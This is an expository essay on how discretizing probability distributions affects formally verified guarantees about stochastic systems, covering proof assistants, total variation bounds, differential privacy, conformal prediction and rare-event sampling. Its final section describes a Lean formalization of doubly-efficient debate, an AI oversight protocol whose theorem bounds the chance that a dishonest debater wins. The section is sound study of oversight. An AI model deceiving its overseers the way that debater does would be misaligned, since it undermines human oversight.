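# What discretizing probability costs when machine-checking guarantees about stochastic systems

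## What a machine-checked claim about a random system says

A stochastic system is a program or process whose behaviour depends partly on chance. Guarantees about such systems are statements about probability, for example that a sampler fails with probability at most 0.001, or that a published statistic reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data. Tests can estimate a probability, but a sufficiently rare failure will not show up in any practical number of tests. Researchers therefore also prove such guarantees mathematically and check the proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks every step of a formal proof against stated definitions and axioms.

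Before proving anything, the user has to write down a probability distribution. It may be a finite table, an infinite list, or a measure, which is more general and can describe continuous quantities such as a random real number. Because tables are by far the easiest to reason about, users may discretize, replacing the continuous distribution with a table or something close to one. Discretizing changes some statements from true to false and others from false to true.

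### What a proof assistant checks

The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) explains this process to statisticians, using Lean as the example. The kernel contains little beyond the rules of logic. Real numbers, integrals and the theorems about them are in a library, Mathlib, which rests on three axioms. The kernel has checked every theorem in the library, but anyone who cites one must prove that each of its hypotheses holds. On paper, a statistician can write "by dominated convergence" to swap a limit and an integral. In Lean, the file does not compile unless the statistician also supplies a proof that the functions are measurable (a condition explained below), a dominating function, and proofs that this function is integrable,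 that it does dominate, and that the functions converge.

An accepted proof thus shows that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, definitions and axioms. The checker will accept a theorem that assumes more than the textbook version does. Users can also declare their own axioms, or close an unfinished step with the keyword `sorry`. Lean's command `#print axioms` reveals both, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists the three axioms that a reader should expect to find. An extra axiom is not necessarily a problem. In *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their work in Rocq but admitted as axioms two standard facts about integrals that their library lacked. Kernel bugs also occur, though *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes them as rare, and Lean users can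 check an important proof with several independently written kernels.

A kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what the user thinks they mean. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*: a checked theorem that `mul x y = mul y x` is not a result about multiplication if `mul` is defined as some other operation. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce proofs, warns that a statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` need not be the Riemann hypothesis, so someone has to read the statement. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the human authors checked whether each formal statement matched the original result.

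A theorem about a random system may account for chance in its hypotheses, by assuming that a bad outcome did not occur. The main theorem of Avigad and colleagues concerns a method the company StarkWare uses to certify that a program ran to completion. The method picks a pseudorandom element of a finite set of numbers. They proved that only a few values could make it accept a false claim, and the final theorem assumes that the chosen value is not one of them. That assumption does not mention probability. To conclude that a false certificate is very unlikely, a reader must add that the generator's choice is close to uniform.

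### Events, distributions and densities

An *event* is a set of possible outcomes. For a die roll, "an even number" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A *distribution* assigns probabilities to events, and a fair die's distribution assigns this event 1/2. If the outcomes are finite in number or countable (meaning they can be listed one after another without missing any), a *probability mass function*, or PMF, specifies the whole distribution. It is a table of outcomes and their probabilities, and an event's probability is the sum of the entries for its outcomes. The table can be infinite. For example, the first head in a series of fair coin flips comes on flip 1 with probability 1/2, flip 2 with probability 1/4, flip 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

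A real number drawn uniformly from the interval [0,1] cannot be described by such a table. All points are equally likely, and if each had the same probability *p* above zero, any set of more than 1/*p* points would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. Every point therefore has probability zero, and a table would contain only zeros. Probabilities have to be assigned to sets of points instead. For example, the number falls between 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, the length of that interval.

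A *measure* assigns sizes to sets so that the empty set gets zero and a set made of countably many non-overlapping pieces gets the sum of the pieces' sizes. Length is one example, and a probability distribution is a measure that gives the whole space size 1. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) recounts how Vitali showed in 1905 that some sets cannot have a size. He cut the interval from 0 to 1 into countably many pieces that are shifted copies of one another, with whatever runs off one end coming back at the other. Copies should have equal length, but if that length were zero, the pieces would add up to zero, and if it were positive, they would add up to infinity. Neither matches the interval's length of 1. A measure therefore assigns sizes only to a collection of *measurable sets*, which for length includes every interval but not Vitali's pieces. A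 proof about a continuous distribution has to show that the sets and functions it uses are measurable. A proof about a countable table doesn't need this step, because every set of outcomes can count as measurable.

A *density* is a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. The uniform draw has density 1 everywhere on [0,1]. The larger of two independent uniform draws, an example that Liu and colleagues work through, has density 2*x*. The area under 2*x* from 0 to 1/2 is 1/4, so the larger draw falls below 1/2 with probability 1/4. The height of the curve is not a probability, because it can exceed 1, and 2*x* reaches 2 at *x* = 1.

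An *atom* is a single outcome with positive probability, such as any face of a die. Distributions can mix the two kinds. A day's rainfall, for example, has an atom at zero, for dry days, and spreads continuously over the positive amounts. Overlooking atoms can break a proof. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) formalized in Lean a standard result about learning a threshold from examples. Two textbooks prove a closely related result by choosing an interval that ends at the true threshold and has probability exactly ε, for some small ε. Such an interval may not exist. If a fair coin returns 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.5, every interval that ends at the threshold has probability 0 or 0.5, so none has probability 0.25. The theorem is still true, but the hardest part of the formalization was defining the interval correctly for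 all distributions and proving that the definition works.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 are 0.1 apart.

### Three meanings of "discretizing"

People use the word for changes to three different things: the outcomes, the probabilities and the supply of randomness.

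A probability measure on finitely or countably many outcomes can be written as a table of probabilities, but the entries can be arbitrarily complicated. Saad, Freer and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximate Sampling from Discrete Probability Distributions*, give the example of three outcomes with probabilities 1/π, 1/*e* and the remainder. The binary digits of 1/π and 1/*e* never end or settle into a repeating pattern, so no finite table of digits can store them exactly.

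Giving the probabilities finite precision means cutting each entry to, say, *k* binary digits. The shortened entries may no longer add up to 1, so someone must choose which to adjust. A very small probability may also become zero, which rules out an outcome that was possible. This barely changes the total variation distance, but it makes relative entropy, a measure of error from information theory, infinite.

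The last kind of discretizing limits the random bits. A sampler that always stops within *k* fair coin flips has 2ᵏ equally likely sequences to work with, so it has at most 2ᵏ outcomes, and each has a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. Such a sampler can produce an event of probability 1/4, but never one of probability 3/10, however large *k* is. Without the bound, a sampler can produce 3/10 by flipping four coins and reading them as a number from 0 to 15. It returns "yes" on 0 to 2, returns "no" on 3 to 9, and starts again on 10 to 15. This takes 6.4 flips on average, with no upper limit. Unlimited flips can even produce a distribution with no atoms, since an infinite sequence of flips, read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, gives a uniform real number. Exact samplers for continuous distributions generate these digits only as needed.

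### The ideal model, the formal model and the deployed sampler

Any verified claim about a random system involves three distributions. The *ideal model* is the one the guarantee is meant to describe, for instance a uniform real number. The *formal model* is the one the user defines in the proof assistant. The *deployed sampler* is the running program, with the distribution it actually produces. The proof is about the formal model, so it leaves a modelling gap between the ideal and formal models and an implementation gap between the formal model and the deployed sampler.

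Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that correctness proofs relate a program to a model, and that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. Smith's example was the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which indicated a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar signals.

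*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a modelling gap in cryptographic software. A routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The formal specification did not rule out the mistake, so every proof obligation went through. Only tests against known answers for the larger versions exposed it. In probability, people often introduce a modelling gap deliberately by replacing an interval with a grid. They can then write the ideal model into the proof assistant too and prove a bound on the difference, but people must still judge whether that ideal model is the right one.

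The implementation gap is harder to address within a proof. *LARK* (2026), a system for checking GPU code written by language models, treats the code's arithmetic as exact operations on real numbers. It separately lists the facts that no proof of this kind can establish, including that the machine model matches the hardware. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) has the same difficulty with a testing procedure that must never exceed a budget. Its Lean proof is about real numbers, so rounding in the actual program could exceed the budget by an amount that the proof cannot capture.

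Rounding occurs because machines store most fractions as *floating-point numbers*, which have finite precision. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) describes the common 64-bit format, which has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. An implicit leading 1 brings the total to 53 significant bits, compared with 24 in the 32-bit format. Just above 1, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and the machine rounds any result that falls between two of them to one or the other.

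Programs also depart from the mathematics in their randomness. Most take their random bits from a *pseudorandom generator*, a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long stream meant to look random. The documentation of Python's *random* module calls its generator "completely deterministic" and notes that most shuffles of a long list can never occur, because a list of more than 2,080 items has more possible orderings than the generator has steps before it repeats itself. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the state of the graphics-processor generator is a 64-bit seed and a 64-bit position in the stream, which together determine everything the generator will draw.

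### Two draws on a 16-point grid

Let *X* and *Y* be independent uniform draws from [0,1], and compare them with independent uniform draws from the 16 points 0, 1/16, 2/16, …, 15/16.

| Event | Uniform on [0,1] | 16-point grid | Grid of *n* points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = *Y* | 0 | 0.0625 | 1/*n* |
| *X* < *Y* | 0.5 | 0.46875 | 1/2 − 1/(2*n*) |
| *X* is rational | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the continuous case, the pair (*X*, *Y*) is a random point in a square. The event *X* = *Y* is the diagonal, which has no area, and the triangles on either side each have area 1/2. On the grid there are 256 equally likely pairs. Sixteen are ties and the other 240 split evenly, so *X* < *Y* has probability 120/256. For the last row, the rational numbers are countable and each has probability 0 in the continuous case, so their total probability is also 0. On the grid the total is 1 because every grid point is rational.

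A finer grid fixes the problems in the first two rows but not the one in the third. It doesn't reduce the total variation distance either, which is 1, the largest possible value, for every *n*, because the event "*X* lies on the grid" has probability 0 under the continuous distribution and 1 under the discrete one. Ties can matter in practice even on fine grids. The finest evenly spaced grid on the interval whose points are all 32-bit floating-point numbers has 2²⁴ points, and 10,000 independent draws from it contain about three tied pairs on average.

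A real computer, however, draws its random numbers from a grid. Python's basic `random()` function returns only multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so *X* is always rational, and ties and exact zeros are possible. In *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees*, Saad and Lee (2025) point out that including or omitting the endpoints of the interval makes no difference in the idealized mathematics, but in finite precision the endpoints have positive probability. For example, a standard method for generating exponentially distributed numbers takes the logarithm of a uniform draw. In a continuous formal model, one can prove that the result is finite with probability 1, but a program that uses this method will occasionally take the logarithm of zero and get minus infinity or an error. A formal model on the program's own grid would have forced the user to handle that case. Saad and Lee counted about 90 user-reported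 issues with random-number algorithms in three popular Python libraries, almost all of them related to numerical error.

So a discrete formal model can be closer to the deployed sampler than a continuous one, if it is the right discrete model. The 16-point grid gives a tie a probability of 1/16. The true probability in Python is about 10⁻¹⁶, assuming fair random bits, so the continuous model's answer of zero is far closer. Under the same assumption, a grid of 2⁵³ points would match a single draw exactly. For more elaborate samplers, the exact output probabilities may be unknown. According to Saad and Lee, the output distribution is intractable to work out for any generator in the GNU Scientific Library that calls its uniform source two or more times.

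## Which kinds of guarantee survive an approximate distribution

We may be able to prove that a sampler's output distribution lies within a certain distance of a known one, even if we can't work out the distribution exactly. How useful that bound is depends on the guarantee. Some guarantees weaken by a small amount that is easy to compute, while others become false however small the error is. The first step is therefore to write the guarantee down and identify what kind of claim it is.

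Below, *P* is the distribution the proof is about, *Q* is the distribution that replaces it, and *h* is the total variation distance between them. The arithmetic is the same whether *P* and *Q* are the formal model and the deployed sampler, or the ideal model and the formal one.

### Probabilities, averages and repeated draws

By the definition of *h*, an event's probabilities under *P* and *Q* differ by at most *h*. If a randomized self-test misses a fault with probability at most 0.001 under *P*, it misses one with probability at most 0.001 + *h* under *Q*. The bound *h* also applies to anything a program computes from the draw, because an event about the result is also an event about the draw.

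If a quantity always lies between 0 and *B*, replacing *P* by *Q* changes its expectation (its probability-weighted average) by at most *Bh*. The expectation is the area under the curve that shows, for each *t* from 0 to *B*, the probability that the quantity exceeds *t*. Replacing *P* by *Q* moves this curve by at most *h* at every point, and the curve is *B* wide. For a warehouse robot that can do at most $10,000 of damage per run, an error of *h* = 0.000001 changes the expected damage by at most one cent.

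No such bound exists for a quantity without a cap. Suppose that *Q* agrees with *P* except that, with probability 0.000001, the damage is a trillion dollars. The distance is still at most 0.000001, but the expected damage rises by about a million dollars. Running times have the same problem. The sampler for probability 3/10 described earlier uses 6.4 coin flips on average, but a version that hangs forever once in a million runs has an infinite average running time. Bounding the change in the expectation of an uncapped quantity requires some control of large values under both distributions. For example, if the mean square of the quantity is at most *M* under each, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to 2√(*Mh*). With *M* = 1 and *h* = 0.000001, this is 0.002, much larger than the bound for a quantity between 0 and 1.

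When *P* and *Q* are at distance *h*, one draw from each can be generated jointly, using what is called a coupling, so that the two differ with probability *h*. Over *n* independent pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most *nh*, so the probability of any event about the whole sequence changes by at most *nh*. The bound also holds when draws depend on earlier ones, as long as each draw's distribution stays within *h* of its model after every possible history.

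Suppose *n* = 1,000 and *h* = 0.000001, so *nh* = 0.001. If a proof shows that a system's failure probability over 1,000 draws is at most 0.001, the true probability could be 0.002, twice the proved bound. To keep the addition to at most one per cent of that bound, *h* would have to be 0.00000001 or less.

The bound *nh* is sometimes nearly exact. If the error is a bad outcome that *P* rules out and *Q* produces once in a million draws, it turns up within 1,000 draws with probability 0.0009995. In other cases *nh* is much too large. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.500001 is also at distance 0.000001 from a fair one, but 1,000 flips of it are only about 0.000025 away from 1,000 fair flips, because such a slight bias takes many flips to detect. The error bound also depends on the order of the steps. The number of failures in 1,000 draws can range from 0 to 1,000, so applying the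 rule for expectations to the whole sequence gives an error of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whereas adding up the errors in the 1,000 separate failure probabilities gives 0.001.

### Ratios

Some guarantees bound the ratio of two probabilities, and a small additive error in either one can make that ratio arbitrarily large. Differential privacy is the main example. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a mechanism, a random function that takes a dataset and publishes a result. The mechanism is ε-private, or has *pure* differential privacy, if for any two neighbouring datasets (which differ in one person's record) and any set *S* of results, the probability of *S* under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. When ε is small, an observer learns little from the result about which dataset produced it.

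Suppose a hospital publishes a count of patients plus random integer noise, where the noise equals *k* with probability proportional to e^(−|*k*|). Changing the count by one changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*, so the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1. Now suppose the program never returns noise beyond ±20, which excludes outcomes with a total probability of about 1.1 in a billion. The probability of publishing 31 is then about one in a billion if the true count is 11, but zero if it is 10. Pure privacy requires the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, so it fails for every ε. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a relaxed definition that de Medeiros and colleagues also formalize, fails too. It limits an average of powers of the ratio between a result's probabilities under the two datasets, and that average is infinite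 if a result is possible under only one of them. Attackers have exploited gaps of this sort in real noise generators.

What survives is *approximate* differential privacy, which allows an extra δ: the probability of *S* under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Write *P* and *P*′ for the intended output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and *Q* and *Q*′ for the ones that replace them, each within *h* of its original. Then

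*Q*(*S*) ≤ *P*(*S*) + *h* ≤ e^ε *P*′(*S*) + δ + *h* ≤ e^ε (*Q*′(*S*) + *h*) + δ + *h*.

The new mechanism therefore has the same ε, but its δ increases to δ + (1 + e^ε)*h*. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to samplers that approach their target distribution step by step, so that *h* shrinks as the sampler runs. The paper also applies the rule in reverse to show that if the target is not private at some level, a sampler that comes arbitrarily close to it cannot remain private at that level.

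With ε = 1 and a sampling error of *h* = 0.000001, a mechanism that was purely private ends up with δ = 0.0000037. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) suggests a δ of at most 0.000001, so the δ from sampling error alone exceeds the suggested maximum. If the published result depends on 1,000 such draws, δ can reach 0.0037. The factor e^ε also makes the error matter more when the privacy setting is weak. At ε = 10, one draw with the same error gives δ = 0.022.

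In differential privacy, δ and ε give different guarantees. A mechanism that publishes the entire database with probability δ can still satisfy the definition of approximate differential privacy, as de Medeiros and colleagues note. Another mechanism might pick one of a million people at random and publish that person's record. Changing one record changes the output distribution by a total variation distance of one in a million, yet every publication exposes somebody. A small total variation distance between neighbouring outputs therefore does not establish pure privacy, as *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) points out. Pure privacy does limit that distance, and with ε = 1 it keeps neighbouring outputs within 0.46 of each other.

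There are two ways to keep a pure guarantee. The first is to bound the relative error instead of the additive error. If the probabilities that *Q* and *P* assign to any event differ by at most a factor of e^η, and likewise for *Q*′ and *P*′, the chain of inequalities gives pure privacy with ε + 2η. This bound requires *Q* to have exactly the same possible results as *P*. The second is to add more noise afterwards. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) gives a procedure that turns an approximately private output into a purely private one, partly by adding Laplace noise, but that noise must come from a sampler without the same defect.

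Conditional probabilities are also ratios. If a condition has probability *c*, replacing *P* by *Q* can change a probability conditional on it by up to *h*/*c*. Suppose a monitor flags one output in 100,000, and the guarantee is that at least 95% of flagged outputs are harmful. If *h* = 0.000001, then *h*/*c* is 0.1, and the true share could be as low as 85%.

### Fine grids and weak convergence

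None of these rules help when a fine grid replaces a continuous distribution, because the distance between the two is 1 whatever the spacing. The grid is still a good approximation in another sense, usually made precise as *weak convergence*. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to *P* if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its expectation under *P*. A continuous function changes little when its input moves a little, so its value barely depends on whether a number lies exactly on the grid or very close to it.

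By the portmanteau theorem, weak convergence ensures that an event's probability converges to its probability under *P* whenever the event's boundary has probability zero under *P*. The boundary consists of the points that have both members and non-members of the event arbitrarily close to them. For "between 0.2 and 0.5", the boundary is the two endpoints, which have probability zero under a uniform draw. The event has probability 5/16, or 0.3125, on the 16-point grid, and its probability approaches 0.3 on finer grids. For two draws, the boundary of *X* < *Y* is the diagonal of the square, which has no area, which is why the grid probability rose towards 1/2. The theorem does not cover "*X* is rational", because every number has rationals and irrationals arbitrarily close to it, so the boundary is the whole interval and has probability 1.

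A boundary can also have positive probability in ordinary claims. Suppose a limiter caps a vehicle's speed at exactly 30 km/h, and in the model the vehicle is at the cap half of the time and never exceeds it. In a sequence of approximations, rounding puts the cap slightly above 30, by an amount that shrinks to zero. These approximations converge weakly to the model, but in each one the vehicle exceeds 30 half of the time. The boundary of "above 30" is the single point 30, which is an atom of the model's distribution. A guarantee with some margin, such as "never above 30.1", holds in all sufficiently fine approximations of this kind.

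Weak convergence alone gives no error bound for a particular grid, but a coupling, which pairs each exact draw with an approximate one, often does. If paired draws never differ by more than *w*, an event's probability under the approximate distribution *Q* is at most the probability under the exact distribution *P* of landing in the event or within *w* of it. For example, rounding a uniform draw down to a grid of *n* points moves it by less than 1/*n*, so the bound holds with *w* = 1/*n*. Similarly, if a function's output changes by at most *L* times the change in its input, its expectation changes by at most *Lw*.

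Weak convergence does not preserve unbounded expectations either. A distribution that gives probability 1/*n* to the value *n*, and the rest to zero, converges weakly to a constant zero as *n* grows, but its expectation is always 1. Weak convergence also does not preserve privacy. Suppose that an average is 0 for one dataset and 1/3 for its neighbour, and that a program adds noise drawn from the multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Since 1/3 is not a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ for any *k*, the two datasets never produce the same result, and a single published number reveals which dataset was used. This is true however fine the grid is, even if both output distributions converge weakly to perfectly private ones.

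### "Never" and "almost surely"

If *P* and *Q* are within total variation distance *h*, an outcome with probability zero under *P* has probability at most *h* under *Q*. A guarantee that the outcome never occurs then weakens to a probability of at most *nh* over *n* draws, which is enough for some purposes. Keeping the original guarantee requires a proof that *Q* can produce only outcomes that *P* can produce. This may be easier than bounding the error, because the proof doesn't depend on the probabilities. For example, a controller that picks its action from a list of permitted ones never takes a forbidden action, however biased the pick. A robustness certificate also guarantees that something never happens, in this case that a classifier's answer changes within some radius, and rounding can make that guarantee false.

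A guarantee that holds "almost surely" holds with probability 1, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Under a continuous distribution, the set of all numbers a computer can store has probability zero. A theorem that holds almost surely may therefore fail for every number the program will ever use.

*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) shows that a guarantee proved for almost all real inputs can fail at every number a machine can represent. Machine-learning libraries use automatic differentiation to compute the derivatives they need for training. Earlier work had proved it correct "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of measure zero. The exceptions come from functions with a kink, such as ReLU, which returns *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Common libraries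 take its derivative at 0 to be 0. The expression ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x*, so its derivative is 1, but at *x* = 0 the libraries return 0. Lee and colleagues add up similar terms, with one kink at every machine number, to build a program that computes *x* plus a constant but whose computed derivative is wrong at every machine number.

They then replaced the "almost everywhere" claim with one they could prove by counting. For networks in which every neuron has its own additive constant (a bias), automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever one exists. The share of representable parameter settings at which no derivative exists is at most the number of kinks in the network divided by the number of machine numbers. For a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit parameters, that is about 0.0002. With 16-bit parameters there are only 65,536 machine numbers, so the bound exceeds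 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound also weights all representable settings equally, but training does not reach them with equal probability.

A theorem about language models has the same structure. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and they found parameters for which it is not zero. Random starting parameters drawn from a density therefore fall outside this measure-zero set with probability 1, and they showed that training does not move the parameters into it. The result matters for privacy because anyone who stores the internal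 states may in effect be storing the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from the states of a small model without error.

The proof treats parameters and states as real numbers, but both have finite precision in practice, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. The literal claim must therefore fail for long prompts. A state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some must share a state. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared states in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts from ordinary text and code, nor in tests on models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports none at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but a modest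 number when those values had only 4 bits. The tests support a practical claim about typical prompts rather than the theorem itself.

### Ties

Many statistical guarantees depend only on how numbers rank, and their proofs often assume that there are no ties, which is true almost surely for continuous distributions. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching a guarantee to a model's answers, illustrates the effect of ties. The method returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. The user takes *n* calibration questions with known answers and computes a score for how badly each correct answer fits its question. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

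The proof requires the *n* + 1 questions to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If all the scores differ, the correct answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It is in the set if its rank is at most *k*, which happens with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). This probability is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

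If some scores are equal, we can imagine breaking the ties at random, which makes the rank uniform again. An answer with rank at most *k* still has a score no higher than the threshold, so the lower bound still holds. But an answer with a rank above *k* can now tie with the threshold and be included too, so the upper bound may fail. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, correct the upper bound by adding the probability that the new score ties with any calibration score. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) instead adds the largest possible number of tied scores at the threshold, divided by *n* + 1.

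The excess coverage can be large. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and without ties the coverage is exactly 90%. If the score for a correct answer is instead either 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, the 90th smallest of 99 scores is almost certainly 1. The set then contains every possible answer, so it is useless despite its nearly 100% coverage. Rounding continuous scores to machine precision is much less harmful because it creates few ties and keeps the scores exchangeable by applying the same function to each.

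Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, use scores that often tie. A cheap language model answers a question if its conformal set contains a single answer, and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. An answer's score is one minus the share of 16 sampled responses that gave it, so only 17 scores are possible. Their limit on the rate of wrong answers uses only the lower bound, so ties do not affect it. They acknowledge that the upper bound can fail for these scores, and say this is why their sets sometimes missed the correct answer less often than α. Yet they quote the upper bound in their calibration advice, with an excess of at most 0.005 for 200 calibration questions. Anyone who budgets for the larger model on that basis could pay for more calls than expected.

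Discretization can also invalidate exact results by creating ties between scores. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026), by Yang, Liu and colleagues, extends conformal calibration to a series of decisions, with a deterministic core of the theory checked in Lean. For scores without atoms, the paper derives the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, for any data distribution. With ties, only the lower bounds carry over. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to a randomized version of the method that avoids this problem.

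### Rare events

An additive error of *h* gives little information about events rarer than *h*. If a proof bounds the failure probability at one in a billion and the sampler's error is one in a million, the combined bound is 1.001 in a million, nearly all of it from the sampler. *Q* may also give a rare failure zero probability, in which case a simulation built on *Q* will never produce that failure, however many times it runs.

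The Box–Muller method, one of the standard ways to generate normally distributed numbers, does this. It takes two uniform draws *u*₁ and *u*₂ and returns √(−2 ln *u*₁) · cos(2π*u*₂). The cosine is never larger than 1, so a large result needs a small *u*₁. If the smallest positive value that the uniform source can return is 2⁻²⁴, as on the evenly spaced 32-bit grid described earlier, and the program rejects zero, the result can never exceed

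√(−2 ln 2⁻²⁴) = √(48 ln 2) ≈ 5.77.

A true normal variable lies more than 5.77 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, with probability about 8 in a billion. If a sensor's error is normal, it will exceed six standard deviations about twice in a billion readings. A simulation with this generator will never produce such an error, so a proof that it cannot occur would hold for the program but not for the sensor. A smallest value of 2⁻⁵³ raises the generator's limit from 5.77 to 8.57 standard deviations and reduces the missing probability to about 10⁻¹⁷.

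Saad and Lee describe a similar limit for exponentially distributed numbers. A typical generator based on a 32-bit random integer can produce values only up to 22.18, while their generator, built from accurate formulas for both ends of the distribution, reaches 103.97. Language-model samplers that round small token probabilities to zero also remove rare outcomes. This loss is welcome if the rare outcome is harmful and the guarantee concerns the program itself. The guarantee fails if the program models the real world, or if privacy requires an outcome to stay possible. A claim about rare events needs a relative error bound that holds in the tail.

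### Claims and what breaks them

In the table, *h* is the total variation error per draw.

| Claim | What preserves it, and at what cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| An event has probability at most *p* | Small *h*; the bound becomes *p* + *h* | An *h* as large as *p* |
| The expectation of a quantity in [0, *B*] | Small *h*; moves by at most *Bh* | A very large *B* |
| The expectation of an unbounded quantity | A limit on large values under both distributions | A rare, enormous value |
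| An event over *n* draws | Small *nh*; moves by at most *nh* | Many draws |
| A probability given a condition of probability *c* | Small *h*/*c*; moves by at most *h*/*c* | A rare condition |
| Pure ε-privacy | A relative error bound, or an exact sampler | A result possible for only one of two neighbouring datasets |
| Approximate (ε, δ)-privacy | Small *h*; δ grows by (1 + e^ε)*h* | Large ε, or many draws |
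| An event's probability, with a fine grid replacing a continuous distribution | A boundary of probability zero; the error vanishes as the grid gets finer | An atom on the boundary, or an event such as "is rational" |
| "Never" | Proof that no new outcomes are possible; otherwise "at most *nh*" | One extra outcome |
| "Almost surely", over real numbers | A separate count of the exceptions among machine numbers | Exceptions that include the machine numbers |
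| Conformal coverage of at least 1 − α | Exchangeable scores, with or without ties | Calibration data unlike the new case |
| Conformal coverage of at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) | Distinct scores, or random tie-breaking | Scores with few possible values |
| The probability of a rare event | A relative error bound in the tail | A sampler that cuts off the tail |

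## Choosing between finite, countable and measure-theoretic distributions

After deciding what kind of claim to prove, a user has to pick a data type for the distribution. Current proof assistant libraries offer finite tables, countable tables and measures. The more general types cover more distributions, but the user has to prove extra conditions before applying a theorem.

### Finite weights

The simplest type is a table with finitely many non-zero entries. Over a collection of values α, it consists of a function *w* from α to the real numbers with

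*w*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x*, *w*(*x*) ≠ 0 for only finitely many *x*, and Σ *w*(*x*) = 1.

A finite distribution is a table that gives each of finitely many outcomes *x* a weight *w*(*x*). The average of a function *g* is the finite sum Σ *w*(*x*)*g*(*x*), so it always exists. Such a table can describe a die roll, or the output of any sampler that stops within a fixed number of coin flips. It can't describe the number of flips until the first head, which has no upper limit. Infotheo, a Rocq library for information theory, is built on finite distributions. A Lean library from Verified zkEVM, a project on cryptographic proof systems, has a version whose weights are fractions, so that one can compute with the table as well as prove things about it.

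Finite distributions were enough to formalize doubly-efficient debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue about the result of a long computation that repeatedly queries a source of random yes-or-no answers, such as a human judge, and a verifier with far fewer resources has to decide which system is right. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) describes a Lean proof of the main theorem.

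The protocol builds the computation one random bit at a time. At each step the first system, Alice, states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the second system, Bob, accepts this number, the protocol draws the bit with that probability. If Bob objects, the verifier samples the disputed answer many times, compares the result with Alice's number, and ends the debate. By the theorem, an honest debater gets the right answer accepted with probability at least 3/5. The number of queries the verifier makes does not grow with the length of the computation, as long as small changes in the judge's answer probabilities have a limited effect on the final result.

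Irving wrote a custom type for finite distributions instead of using Mathlib's countable one, because real-valued averages over a countable distribution need a proof that they exist. Irving was not certain this was the right design, but had found such proofs in a file comparing the two types annoying enough to choose it.

The choice loses almost nothing here, because a debate has a fixed maximum number of steps and each step draws a bit, so there are finitely many outcomes. The type does rule out a dishonest Alice who picks the stated probability from a continuous distribution. But her chance of winning would then be an average over fixed choices, and the theorem already bounds her chance for each of them.

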